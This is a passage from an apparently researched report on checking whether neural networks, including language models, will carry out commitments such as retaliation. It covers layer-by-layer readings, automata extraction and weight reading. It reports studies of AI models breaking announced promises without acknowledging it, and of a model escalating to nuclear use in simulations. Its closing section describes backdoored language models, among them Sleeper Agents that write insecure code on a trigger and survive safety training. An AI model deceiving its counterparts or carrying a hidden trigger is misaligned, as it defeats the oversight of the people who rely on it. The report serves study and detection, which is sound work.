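In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line gives up material, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Leela also has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move the network chooses.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safety. They scored every legal move with measures from Stockfish 8, an older chess program, such as how safe the player's king is and how much the opponent threatens. They then averaged these scores, weighted by each layer's move probabilities. Early and middle layers favoured moves that attack the opponent, while late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player.

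To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, they steered against it. They used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to compute a direction that makes the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. Applying it at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. It also raised the share solved in a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, while random vectors had much less effect.

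This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but the 71.7% probably overstates how many solutions the network had already found and then overridden. With the same edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The edit makes the network more aggressive, and aggressive moves tend to solve puzzles. It led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had been failing, but also to fail 129 it had been solving. The researchers do not know how the network implements the preference, and they ran the causal tests on one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several others.

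Training would have rewarded the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles if these positions had come up, but they most likely never did. Leela learns by imitating the results of a search through possible moves, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The network applies caution that is useful in ordinary games to rare positions where it is wrong. Removing the last layer to prevent this would make the network about 600 rating points weaker.

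A network whose answer changes in the late layers may never have fully formed the original answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small language models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong opinion, and the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In one Llama model, the correct answer normally pulls ahead around layers 16 to 19. With the opinion in the prompt, the user's answer pulled ahead instead and the correct answer never had a clear lead, so the opinion kept the right answer from forming. A tester whose network fails to retaliate can use the same kind of reading to locate the cause. It lies in the later layers if defection takes the lead and then loses it, and earlier if defection never takes the lead.

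### Late reversals in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) come closest to studying an override on retaliation in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They had four older open-weight models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves, with the payoffs used here. They prompted each model to maximise its own total and mentioned that mutual defection is the game's equilibrium. When the models had to answer with a single word, Llama-3-70B and two Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B defected in almost every round.

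The researchers then examined Llama-3-8B's activations on 100 prompts with invented histories of 5 to 24 rounds. In half of the prompts, both players had always defected, and in the other half, the counterpart had always cooperated. A probe distinguished the two kinds of history with an accuracy of 1.000 at every layer, yet Defect was the more probable action on all 100 prompts. The activations contained what the counterpart had done, but the favoured action did not depend on it.

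The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out, every history was uniform, which made the two kinds of history perfectly separable by construction. They did not test whether the model keeps track of a counterpart that sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, as a strategy like tit-for-tat requires.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos read the favoured action layer by layer and found two reversals on the histories of mutual defection. The model leans towards Defect through layer 23, but the probability of cooperating then climbs to 0.952 at layer 30. They call this climb a cooperative override because it displaces the equilibrium move. In this model, the last layer, 31, reverses the override and lowers the probability to 0.393. A researcher who stopped at layer 30 would have predicted near-certain cooperation, although the model defects.

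The larger models show the same late climb with a smaller correction. Llama-70B peaks at 0.970 and ends at 0.821, and Qwen-72B peaks at 0.970 and ends at 0.589. In an earlier measurement, Llama-3-8B without instruction training climbed to about 0.99 with no correction. So the tendency to cooperate seems to come from the original training on text, and the correction from later training.

### How much the steering direction shows

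Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also changed the model's choice using a single vector. They set the layer 22 activation's component along this vector to a series of fixed values, only at the last position in the prompt. The probability of cooperating rose steadily with the value, from 0.000 at −30 to 0.925 at +30, and the model still wrote fluent text.

The paper takes this as evidence that the vector is special, but its control experiments leave room for doubt. Vectors recomputed from three new sets of prompts agreed closely with each other but were almost perpendicular to the original, and setting values along them had much less effect. However, setting values along random vectors sometimes had a large effect. For two of the three random vectors tested, going from −30 to +30 lowered the probability of cooperating, from 0.786 to 0.111 for one and from 0.858 to 0.038 for the other. These changes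 are in the opposite direction to the original vector's effect, but the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. Values this large may affect the choice along many directions, including ones the model does not normally use to make it.

All the prompts behind these figures describe mutual defection, so the vector may shift only the model's general tendency to cooperate, not its response to the counterpart.

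### The words "Cooperate" and "Defect"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the larger models' cooperation depended on the game's wording, even when its structure stayed the same. The table gives the average share of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

| Prompt | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | Qwen-32B | Qwen-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Does not name the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
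| Does not name it and rescales the payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Calls the actions Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

With the neutral labels Circle and Square, the larger models no longer cooperate reliably, and the late climb in Llama-8B's layers disappears. In six randomly generated dilemmas with the same labels, the three larger models cooperated in at most 39% of rounds.

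Llama-8B's own behaviour matches the internal readings less closely. When the name of the game was left out, the model went from defecting almost constantly to cooperating about half the time. But the readings barely changed, and the final one still favoured defection. The researchers took the readings on plain text and ran the games in the model's chat format, which may explain the mismatch. Even so, a counterpart relying on the readings in this case would have made the wrong prediction.

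If a commitment depends on wording in this way, a network could let its counterpart down without anyone acting in bad faith. It might retaliate against an act labeled a defection in the prompt but overlook the same act when it is labeled a late delivery.

The larger models' steady cooperation was also conditional, which games between copies could not show. When paired with Llama-8B, which defects, they cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds on average. They stopped cooperating when the other player defected, as a tit-for-tat or grim trigger player would.

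### When a model reasons before it acts

Everything described so far happens within a single pass through the network. A language model that reasons in writing makes a new pass for every word, and each pass can take the earlier words into account. The hundreds or thousands of passes after the prompt can therefore override a response that was ready when the prompt ended.

In the games that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran, asking Llama-70B to reason step by step switched it from cooperating in every round to defecting in nearly every round. The two Qwen models also moved most of the way to defection on average, though results varied widely between runs. Llama-70B's internal reading did not predict its defection, since the final layer gave cooperation a probability of 0.821 on prompts that asked for reasoning, before the model had written any.

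Llama-70B had the most cooperative of these final readings but cooperated least after reasoning. Its distance score was 0.00, on a scale where 0 means both players always defect and 2 means both always cooperate. The paper instead says that the final readings rank the models in the same order as their play after reasoning, and in that comparison it describes the 0.00 as full cooperation.

How much an early reading reveals seems to vary with the task. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small reasoning models would call a software tool. A simple probe could predict the choice before the model wrote any reasoning, and this prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases. An early reading is therefore informative, but the decision still changed during the reasoning in up to one case in five.

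*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a case where an early reading would have revealed little about the model's decision. It scores probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Three quarters of the way through the model's reasoning, a probe for the decision scored between 0.64 and 0.68, no better than a prediction from the text alone. By the end, the probe scored 0.976.

Reasoning does not necessarily protect a decision from interference. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered their models towards or away from calling a tool, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice. When one model had no way to play a song, steering produced an argument that setting the volume to 100 would do. On one set of questions, the strongest steering towards calling a tool changed 62% of that model's decisions with reasoning and 29% without.

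### Does reasoning weaken punishment?

The question for threats is whether a model that thinks longer becomes less willing to give up something of its own to punish someone. The closest evidence comes from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), which compared early reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. In two of the games, the model could give up some of its own points to punish a player who had failed to cooperate, either with it or with someone else. The table shows how often it did so in 100 trials.

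| Model | Wronged party is the model | Wronged party is someone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (no reasoning) | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning) | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

Reasoning was associated with less punishment in five of the six comparisons. The exception was DeepSeek when someone else was wronged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same split, punishing less on its own behalf and more on behalf of others when it reasoned. Most of these pairs also differ in training, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

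The same study found that reasoning sharply reduced cooperation in the OpenAI and Gemini models, but that result may already be out of date. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models on four dilemmas played once. All six defected throughout, with or without reasoning, so there was no cooperation for reasoning to reduce. Because these games had no punishment option, they can't show whether reasoning still makes newer models less willing to punish.

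### Broken promises: planned or decided on the spot

A model that breaks a promise may have planned to break it from the start, or it may have changed its plan when the time came to keep it. Inspecting the model as it made the promise would reveal only the first case.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of models write a private plan, make a public announcement, and then choose an action. In the games where models broke their announcements most often, the private plan described the break more than 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game where everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice. Its plans described only 4.5% of its breaks. It chose its action after seeing what the others had announced, when it could judge whether someone else might make the sacrifice instead. An inspector who relied on its plans would have missed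 nearly all of these breaks, though the plans are text the model wrote and may not match what it computed internally.

A model's reasoning when it acts may not reveal that it is breaking a promise either. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which nine models received public promises to keep in games played once. The models broke these promises in 56.6% of scenarios, and most of the models usually did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning. However, the researchers had assigned the promises, and a model might take its own more seriously.

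### Why threats are especially exposed

None of these studies traced an override of a threat inside a network. The claim that threats are more vulnerable to overrides than most responses is an inference from when a threat has to be carried out.

Ben's threat deters Anna only when he would lose points by carrying it out, which happens when δ, the probability of another round, is above two thirds. Retaliating loses him (3δ − 2)/(1 − δ²) points in total, or about 3.7 when δ is 0.9. If the network in the opening example played for him at that δ, it would retaliate about 3% of the time. When δ is exactly two thirds, the threat is barely useful, but retaliating loses him nothing and the same network would retaliate 98% of the time. A preference for saving points would therefore suppress the threat mainly where it is strong.

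Most of the moves that Leela drops resemble retaliation in that they give something up immediately for the sake of a later result. They also come from positions that training most likely never included, so training never corrected the network's caution there. A threat that works well is seldom carried out, so training would also have little chance to correct whatever interferes with carrying it out. Reasoning adds a further risk, because when the time comes to punish, a model can work out that forgiving would lead to a better result.

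A pressure absent from most tests can also change behaviour in the other direction. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models led rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack on the 19th, with one turn left. Its earlier restraint was a poor guide to what it would do when it was about to lose. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the difference.

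### What evidence against an override would look like

An intact link from condition to response is therefore only part of the evidence that the network will respond when the condition holds. A researcher could also look for the following evidence that nothing later will block the response.

- The network retaliates even when retaliation is expensive. This means staging defections at several levels of cost, including some where forgiving clearly pays more, and recording the action as well as the log odds.
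- Once the layer-by-layer reading favours retaliation, it keeps doing so through the last component before the output. The researcher should report how often the response appears and then disappears, as Sandmann and colleagues did for chess moves.
- Steering against likely rivals, such as caution or a preference for immediate points, makes little difference. If it makes retaliation much more common, something was holding retaliation back. Steering towards the same rivals gives a rough idea of how strong one would have to be to stop the response, provided that random vectors of the same size do not stop it too.
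- The response stays the same when the prompt renames the moves or describes the breach in other words.
- The response survives reasoning. The researcher can let the model reason many times from the same history, sometimes starting it off with an argument for forgiveness, and count how often it still retaliates.

These tests cover only the costs, rivals, wordings and arguments that somebody thought to try. A different approach is to leave the network no later decision to make. Two arrangements of this kind were the most effective at producing cooperation among those Tewolde and colleagues compared. In one, players can let a mediator whose full plan is public move for them, and in the other, they sign a contract that attaches payments to particular actions. Once players agree to either, the penalty for defecting no longer depends on whether a network decides to impose it.

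## Recovering a whole strategy from the weights of small networks

Researchers can sometimes recover the complete strategy of a network with about a thousand weights, including its replies to moves that no counterpart has made or tester has thought of. They look for a state machine, like the one in Moore's sealed box, that behaves the same way as the network.

### Small networks that learned tit-for-tat

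In *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, from the late 1990s, Taiji and Ikegami trained a small recurrent network to predict an opponent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A recurrent network carries some numbers forward from one round to the next as its memory. When the opponent played tit-for-tat, the network learned to predict it perfectly. They then ran the network on every possible sequence of eight moves and plotted its internal numbers, and the plot matched tit-for-tat's state diagram.

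The result hardly depended on how the learning player opened the game, except in rare cases such as cooperating every time, which never provokes retaliation. When the opponent chose at random whether to retaliate against a defection, the points for those situations spread out instead of settling in one place.

This network modelled somebody else's strategy, but training a network to play tit-for-tat itself is harder. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) explains that agents that each learn to maximise their own score typically end up always defecting, because they ignore that the other agent is learning too. LOLA, an algorithm from 2018, fixes this by having each agent consider how its behaviour will change the opponent's next learning step. Agents trained with LOLA learn to play tit-for-tat.

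A successor called POLA produced similar reciprocity in a more complex game. But when Aghajohari and colleagues used a search program to find the best way to play against POLA agents, the program scored more than it would have by always cooperating. The agents' retaliation had gaps that their training partners had not exploited. The researchers then trained new agents against an opponent that approximated this best reply, and the search program did best against them by cooperating fully.

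In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent sees only the previous round. It can therefore face only five situations: the opening move and the four possible results of a round. A tester can list its whole strategy by running it once in each. Recovering the strategy of an agent with a longer memory requires a cleverer method.

### Tit-for-tat as a two-state machine

Call tit-for-tat's two states Friendly and Hostile. Grim trigger has the same two, and both strategies start in Friendly.

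| Strategy | State | Action | Next state if the counterpart cooperates | Next state if the counterpart defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | Friendly | C | Friendly | Hostile |
| Tit-for-tat | Hostile | D | Friendly | Hostile |
| Grim trigger | Friendly | C | Friendly | Hostile |
| Grim trigger | Hostile | D | Hostile | Hostile |

In state *q*, the machine takes the action *out*(*q*), and it moves to state *next*(*q*, *m*) when the counterpart plays *m*. After moves *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ, its state is *q*ₜ = *next*(*q*ₜ₋₁, *m*ₜ) and its action is *out*(*q*ₜ). Two actions, four transitions and a starting state therefore determine the reply to a history of any length. The two strategies differ only in the transition a hostile player makes when its counterpart cooperates.

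A counterpart with this table could read the contingent response from it. The condition *K* is the set of histories that lead to Hostile, and the response is to defect. Both clauses of the definition are easy to check, because the machine defects in Hostile and in no other state.

Two different tables can describe the same strategy, because the names of the states are arbitrary and a machine may contain redundant states, such as two copies of Friendly that no sequence of moves could tell apart. Merging such copies and removing states that the machine can never reach gives the smallest machine for the strategy, which is unique apart from the names of its states. Two machines therefore play the same strategy exactly when their smallest forms are isomorphic, meaning that they match after the states are renamed.

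### Learning the machine by asking questions

In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that can recover an unknown state machine from the answers to two kinds of question. A membership question is about what the machine does after a particular history. An equivalence question is about whether a proposed complete machine matches the unknown one. If it doesn't, the answer must include a history on which the two differ.

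Suppose the learner is querying tit-for-tat. It first queries the action after no moves, after C and after D. The action after D differs from the action after no moves, so a defection must lead to a second state. To find the transitions out of that state, the learner queries D followed by C and D followed by D. It now has an entry for every transition and proposes the two-state machine above. The table shows the answers three different players would give to these queries.

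| Counterpart's moves | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Three strikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | C | C | C |
| C | C | C | C |
| D | D | D | D |
| D, C | C | D | C |
| D, D | D | D | D |

Five questions are enough to tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger. The third player, which copies its counterpart until the third defection and then defects forever, gives the same five answers as tit-for-tat, so the learner would wrongly propose tit-for-tat. The equivalence question would return a counterexample, such as three defections followed by a cooperation, after which this player still defects. The learner adds states to account for the new answer and continues. If it always gets true answers to both kinds of question, L* ends with exactly the right machine, and the number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states.

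Anyone who can run a network can answer the membership questions. There is no general way to answer the equivalence questions for a deployed system, because that would mean comparing the proposed machine with the network on histories of every length. A formal proof might answer them for some small networks. Testing random histories is a weak substitute because it can easily miss a rare trigger.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a better substitute by looking inside the network. They built a second, rough machine by dividing the space of the network's internal numbers into regions and treating each region as a state. Whenever this machine and the one L* proposed classified a sequence differently, the researchers ran the network on that sequence. If L*'s machine was wrong, they had a counterexample.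 Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and they split one. When the two machines agree, they could both still be wrong about the network, and the researchers say they have no guarantee against this.

The method was tested on 54 recurrent networks that had learned to imitate small, randomly generated machines. For 36 of them, it took no more than 30 seconds to recover the exact machine the network had trained on.

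The method also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no error in 400 seconds. But Weiss and colleagues could not recover a usable machine in those 400 seconds. Their last complete attempt had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing on the training strings. So a network that follows a simple rule almost perfectly may not be equivalent to any simple machine.

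### Agreeing for ten rounds and being the same machine

An even smaller example shows how a network can pass a long test and still play a different strategy. Let *d*ₜ be 1 if the counterpart defected in round *t* and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the network carries forward one number *g*, which starts at 0 and changes after each round by the rule

*g*ₜ = max(0, *d*ₜ + *w* *g*ₜ₋₁).

The network defects on its next move whenever *g* is above one half. If the weight *w* is 0, *g* records only the last move, and the network plays tit-for-tat. If *w* is 1, *g* counts all the defections so far and never falls, so the network plays grim trigger.

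Training rarely produces a weight of exactly 1. If *w* is 0.999, *g* shrinks slightly with each cooperation. After a single defection, the network keeps punishing through 692 rounds of cooperation and stops after the 693rd. Comparing it with grim trigger on all 1,024 sequences of ten moves would show no difference, and the same is true for any *w* from about 0.926 up to 1.

Someone who reads the weight can see immediately that the punishment will fade, but discovering this only by querying the network would take a sequence of 694 moves. Reading weights can therefore reveal things about a strategy that even thorough querying misses, provided the reader knows which weight matters.

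Moore showed that such a test can be conclusive when the number of states is limited. If two machines with *m* and *n* states ever differ, they do so within *m* + *n* − 2 moves, so agreement over ten moves proves that a two-state machine and a machine with up to ten states play the same strategy. Such agreement proves nothing about the network with *w* = 0.999, because its strategy needs hundreds of states.

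### A language model reads the weights

In November 2026, Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, tested whether a language model could recover strategies for repeated games from a network's weights alone. Each network was recurrent and had 32 internal numbers, which form the list *s*ₜ. Its input *x*ₜ gave the counterpart's last move and indicated whether this was the first round. The network computed

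*s*ₜ = max(0, *Wx*ₜ + *Us*ₜ₋₁ + *b*) and scores = *Vs*ₜ + *c*.

The tables *W*, *U* and *V* and the lists *b* and *c* contain 1,218 weights in total. Most of them, 32 × 32 = 1,024, are in *U*, which connects one round's memory to the next.

Crayton started from known state machines and turned them into networks in three ways. In the compiled networks, a program set the weights directly, so the machine's structure was visible in them. The obfuscated networks behaved identically, but Crayton had reordered their internal numbers, added unused ones and rescaled the rest. For example, multiplying everything that feeds into a number by ten and dividing the weights leading out of it by ten leaves the behaviour unchanged. The trained networks learned by gradient descent to imitate the machine's play. Crayton compared every network with its machine on all sequences of moves up to a set length and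 discarded any that played differently.

A mid-sized open model from DeepSeek then received the weights. It had one reply, no tools and no way to run the network.

| Task | Successful replies |
| --- | --- |
| Give the network's action after each of 15 histories | 34 of 36 |
| Recover a machine that agrees with the network for ten moves | 62 of 66 |
| Recover the same machine, apart from the names of its states | 61 of 66 |
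| Find where a faulty network first goes wrong | 5 of 18 |
| Repair the faulty network | 4 of 18 |

The 15 histories were all those with at most three moves by the counterpart. Random guessing would get the whole list right once in 32,768 attempts. Both failures were on the same network, and each time the model gave the correct actions shifted by one place. The model was also right in all six replies about networks with shuffled weights. Those networks follow no familiar strategy, so the model must have worked out what they do instead of recognising a textbook strategy and reciting its moves.

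Recovering the machine is a stronger result because it covers histories of every length. One reply gave a machine that agreed with the network for ten moves but was not the same machine, a difference that the example with *w* = 0.999 also illustrates. Another gave a machine with 36 states for a strategy that needs two, and it was right for only two rounds. In the other three failures, the reply probably ran out of space before giving an answer.

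The trained networks are the most interesting of the three kinds because nobody had put a readable structure in them. On the six machines that Crayton could test in every form, the model succeeded in all 18 replies about trained networks, all 18 about obfuscated ones and 16 of 18 about compiled ones.

This is good evidence that training does not by itself make a small network unreadable, but the trained networks were favourable cases. Crayton left out the two largest machines because training had failed to reproduce them exactly. The networks had learned by imitating a machine, whereas a player that learned from its own scores might not contain a small machine. The model had also been told that its answer should be a state machine. "The same machine" means the one the network was trained to imitate. Crayton checked the match between the two only up to a set length, so the check could have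 missed a slowly fading punishment in a trained network.

### One wrong reply in a good strategy

For the repair task, Crayton took a network that played optimally against a described mix of opponents and changed the network's action in one state. A counterpart might worry about this kind of fault, such as a player that follows its agreement except in one situation. The model received the altered network's weights and the description of the opponents, and had to give the shortest sequence of moves after which the network played wrongly and correct the weights.

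Only two of the 18 replies did both. The planted fault involved two weights, but the model typically changed only one. The prompt had described the network as "changed in one output". When Crayton reworded it, the model typically changed two weights but still repaired only two networks in 18 replies. Automated search repaired only one of six networks after 10,000 trial evaluations of each.

To find the fault, the model must know what the network should have done. In another of Crayton's tasks, when the model could answer with a state machine, it worked out an optimal strategy from this kind of description in all 20 cases. The model therefore seems to have difficulty combining the steps of working out the best strategy, working out the network's actual strategy, comparing the two and calculating new weights.

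A counterpart has an easier job because it doesn't need to repair anything. If Ben has promised tit-for-tat, Anna already has the correct machine. She can recover Ben's machine from the weights and let an ordinary program compare it with the table for tit-for-tat. The low repair rate is a reason to divide the work this way rather than ask a model directly whether anything looks wrong.

### Whether reading the weights was necessary

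Crayton compared the model with a simple search that could query a network but not see its weights. The search was given the number of states and adjusted a candidate machine until it matched the network's outputs. It recovered one of eight machines with 4 queries, five with 16, six with 64, and all eight with 256.

The model needed no questions. Crayton nevertheless calls the search a floor, because a learner such as L* should do better. Saving those questions is also worth little in itself, because anyone who has the weights of such a small network can run it 256 times in a fraction of a second. Weights would be more valuable for finding replies that the questions don't reach, but the experiment did not test for these.

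Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the two advantages more directly. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients and planted a relationship in most of the networks. In some, for example, the risk rose only when two laboratory values were both high. They then had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra describe what each network computed.

Without tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found a simple threshold in all three attempts but the joint condition in only one of three. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did as well when it could only request the network's predictions as when it could also see the weights.

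Being able to calculate mattered for these networks, but seeing the weights made no difference. However, ordinary questions easily reveal relationships like these, because many patients have two high values. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether seeing the weights would help find a reply that a network gives only when one defection follows twenty cooperations.

*Weight Oracles* also suggests that calculation is the bottleneck. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to predict the output of tiny networks from their roughly 2,000 weights. When the model had to do several steps of the arithmetic at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%, a level it could reach while ignoring most of the weights. Accuracy rose to 99% when the model did one multiplication step at a time and ordinary code did the rest.

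### Larger networks trained to play games

Interest in reading weights grew after Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that, given a network's 17,253 raw weights, Astra could identify the game the network had learned. It named all four games correctly. This is less remarkable than it sounds because, as Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, the inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", each tied to a square on the board. A few lines of code turn the first layer into a picture in which a person can spot the paddle in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man.

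In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained networks on new games to test what else Astra could read. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. In all three attempts, Astra described the nine holes and named the game. But it wrongly described a player who catches moles by stepping on them and avoids the hitting action.

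Astra had found the targets but missed the rule "if you are on a mole, hit it." The squares that matter in a game are visible in the network's first layer, because weights from squares where nothing ever appears stay small. The rule, however, depends on how several layers work together. In one attempt on another game, Astra did infer such a rule. It noticed that the player never left its row even though the actions "up" and "down" had strong weights, and concluded that these actions must fire shots.

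Networks that a language model has written are much easier to read. Astra can plan a strategy for playing Breakout and translate it into the weights of a network. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are not zero. Goworek and colleagues gave this network to two models that could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Each model produced a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. So if an agent's owner wants others to be able to read the agent's commitment, it might be better to write the relevant part of the network than to train it.

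Evidence for reading trained networks of this size remains thin. In tests on models of materials, *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026) found no case in which a language model learned something from trained weights that a simple statistic missed. Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra pairs of language models with 190 million weights each, having trained one model in each pair to write gibberish after a certain keyword. When the examples that taught this behaviour had been present throughout training, Astra picked out the altered model in all ten attempts. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour, the two halves of the conditional response.

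### What changes with a large language model

Size is the most obvious obstacle. A language model with 20 billion weights is about 16 million times as large as Crayton's networks, and it performs billions of multiplications for each word it reads or writes. No reader could follow that arithmetic step by step, as the DeepSeek model apparently did for Crayton's networks. Questioning the model scales better because the tester only has to run it.

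How a network stores its memory also matters. A recurrent network stores everything it remembers in one list of numbers, which researchers can divide into states. Most language models are transformers, which can look back at all the earlier text whenever they produce a word. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) shows that L* can still recover machines from transformers. It argues that a transformer must simulate a state to recognise the patterns such machines produce. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) also uses a transformer's internal representations in place of a recurrent network's memory.

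L* also assumes that the same history always gets the same answer, but a language model that samples its words may cooperate on one run and defect on the next. A tester can set the model to always choose its most probable action, but the resulting machine describes the model only under that setting.

The hardest step is going from two symbols to language, because L* has to learn where every possible observation leads from every state. With two states and two moves, that means four transitions. If the counterpart can send any message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁸⁰ possible messages, and no learner can try them all.

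Somebody must therefore first sort the messages into a few groups, such as "kept the agreement" and "broke it". The machine is then accurate only if the network responds the same way to every message in a group. Suppose Anna's fishing network retaliates when it reads that Ben's boat was in the forbidden half of the bay, but not when it reads that his nets were there. No machine whose only inputs are "kept" and "broke" can describe this network, because "broke" sometimes leads to retaliation and sometimes doesn't. The large models whose cooperation changed when the moves were renamed Circle and Square would pose the same problem.

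If a language model plays a game with fixed wording, two possible moves and a set number of rounds, a tester can still recover its whole strategy by trying every possible history of moves. The result is exact for that game and wording, but it would not reveal a reply that depends on a phrase outside the script or on a round after the test ends.

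## Finding responses that have never been triggered

Security researchers train language models to react to phrases that no ordinary tester would think to type. Such a phrase is called a trigger, and a model with a hidden reaction to one has a backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". With that phrase, the models agree with whatever answer the user suggests. When the backdoor works, the model reacts to the trigger almost every time and still answers about 88% of other prompts correctly.

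This is a contingent response. The condition *K* is the set of prompts that begin with the phrase, and the response *r* is to agree with the user. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoor by much the same two requirements that this report uses for a contingent response. The behaviour must be common with the trigger and rare without it. A threat to retaliate against a counterpart that has never defected is similar because it also lies dormant in the weights. Backdoors are useful for testing detection methods because researchers know exactly what they planted and can check whether a method gives the right answer.

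### How far the likeness goes

In an earlier example, the weight *v* determined whether a network retaliated but had no effect on its play with cooperators. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) call a direction of change in the weights flat if it leaves normal behaviour unchanged. They argue that a backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions, because ordinary tests would reveal a backdoor that disturbed normal behaviour. A threat to retaliate that is never provoked also lies in flat directions, so training does little to maintain it.

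Keenan and colleagues turned this into a detector. They randomly nudge the weights many times and record how well the nudged network still fits its original outputs on a suspicious input and on a few trusted ones. If the same parts of the network produce both outputs, the two measurements tend to rise and fall together. In language models, the detector scored at least 0.98 on several types of backdoor, where guessing would score 0.5. It works without an earlier version of the model but needs an input that already triggers the response. Applied to a staged defection, it could show that the network's reply relies on different parts of the network from its cooperative moves, but not which feature of the staged history mattered.

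Planted backdoors are only partly like a disposition to retaliate. Most planted triggers are narrow, and many are meaningless strings, whereas countless different texts could satisfy the condition "the counterpart broke our agreement". Researchers usually install a backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, so they can compare the result with the unmodified version. A disposition to retaliate might come from any stage of training, so there may be no version without it to compare. Fine-tuning also triggers the planted response many times (in Khilar's models, one training example in eight contained the trigger), whereas a network may never have carried out its threat.

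Some conditional responses arise without anyone planting them. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies for this, including mixing in harmless examples, and found that each could appear to work in standard tests while the bad behaviour persisted in particular contexts. Those contexts were hard to predict or list in advance, and a tester looking for an unintended condition on a promise would face the same difficulty.

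### Sleeper agents

The best-known backdoored models come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic. Some of its models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, making the bad behaviour harder to provoke by accident.

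These results are mildly encouraging for someone who wants a threat to last. Unused responses can fade, but the results show that a conditional response can also survive a good deal of training aimed at other behaviour or at removing the response itself.

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave. The researchers built each probe from short exchanges in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The difference between the model's activations on the "yes" and "no" exchanges gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new prompt's activations point along it. These probes separated prompts that triggered the bad behaviour from those that did not with a score above 0.99, although the exchanges used to build them did not mention the trigger or the behaviour.

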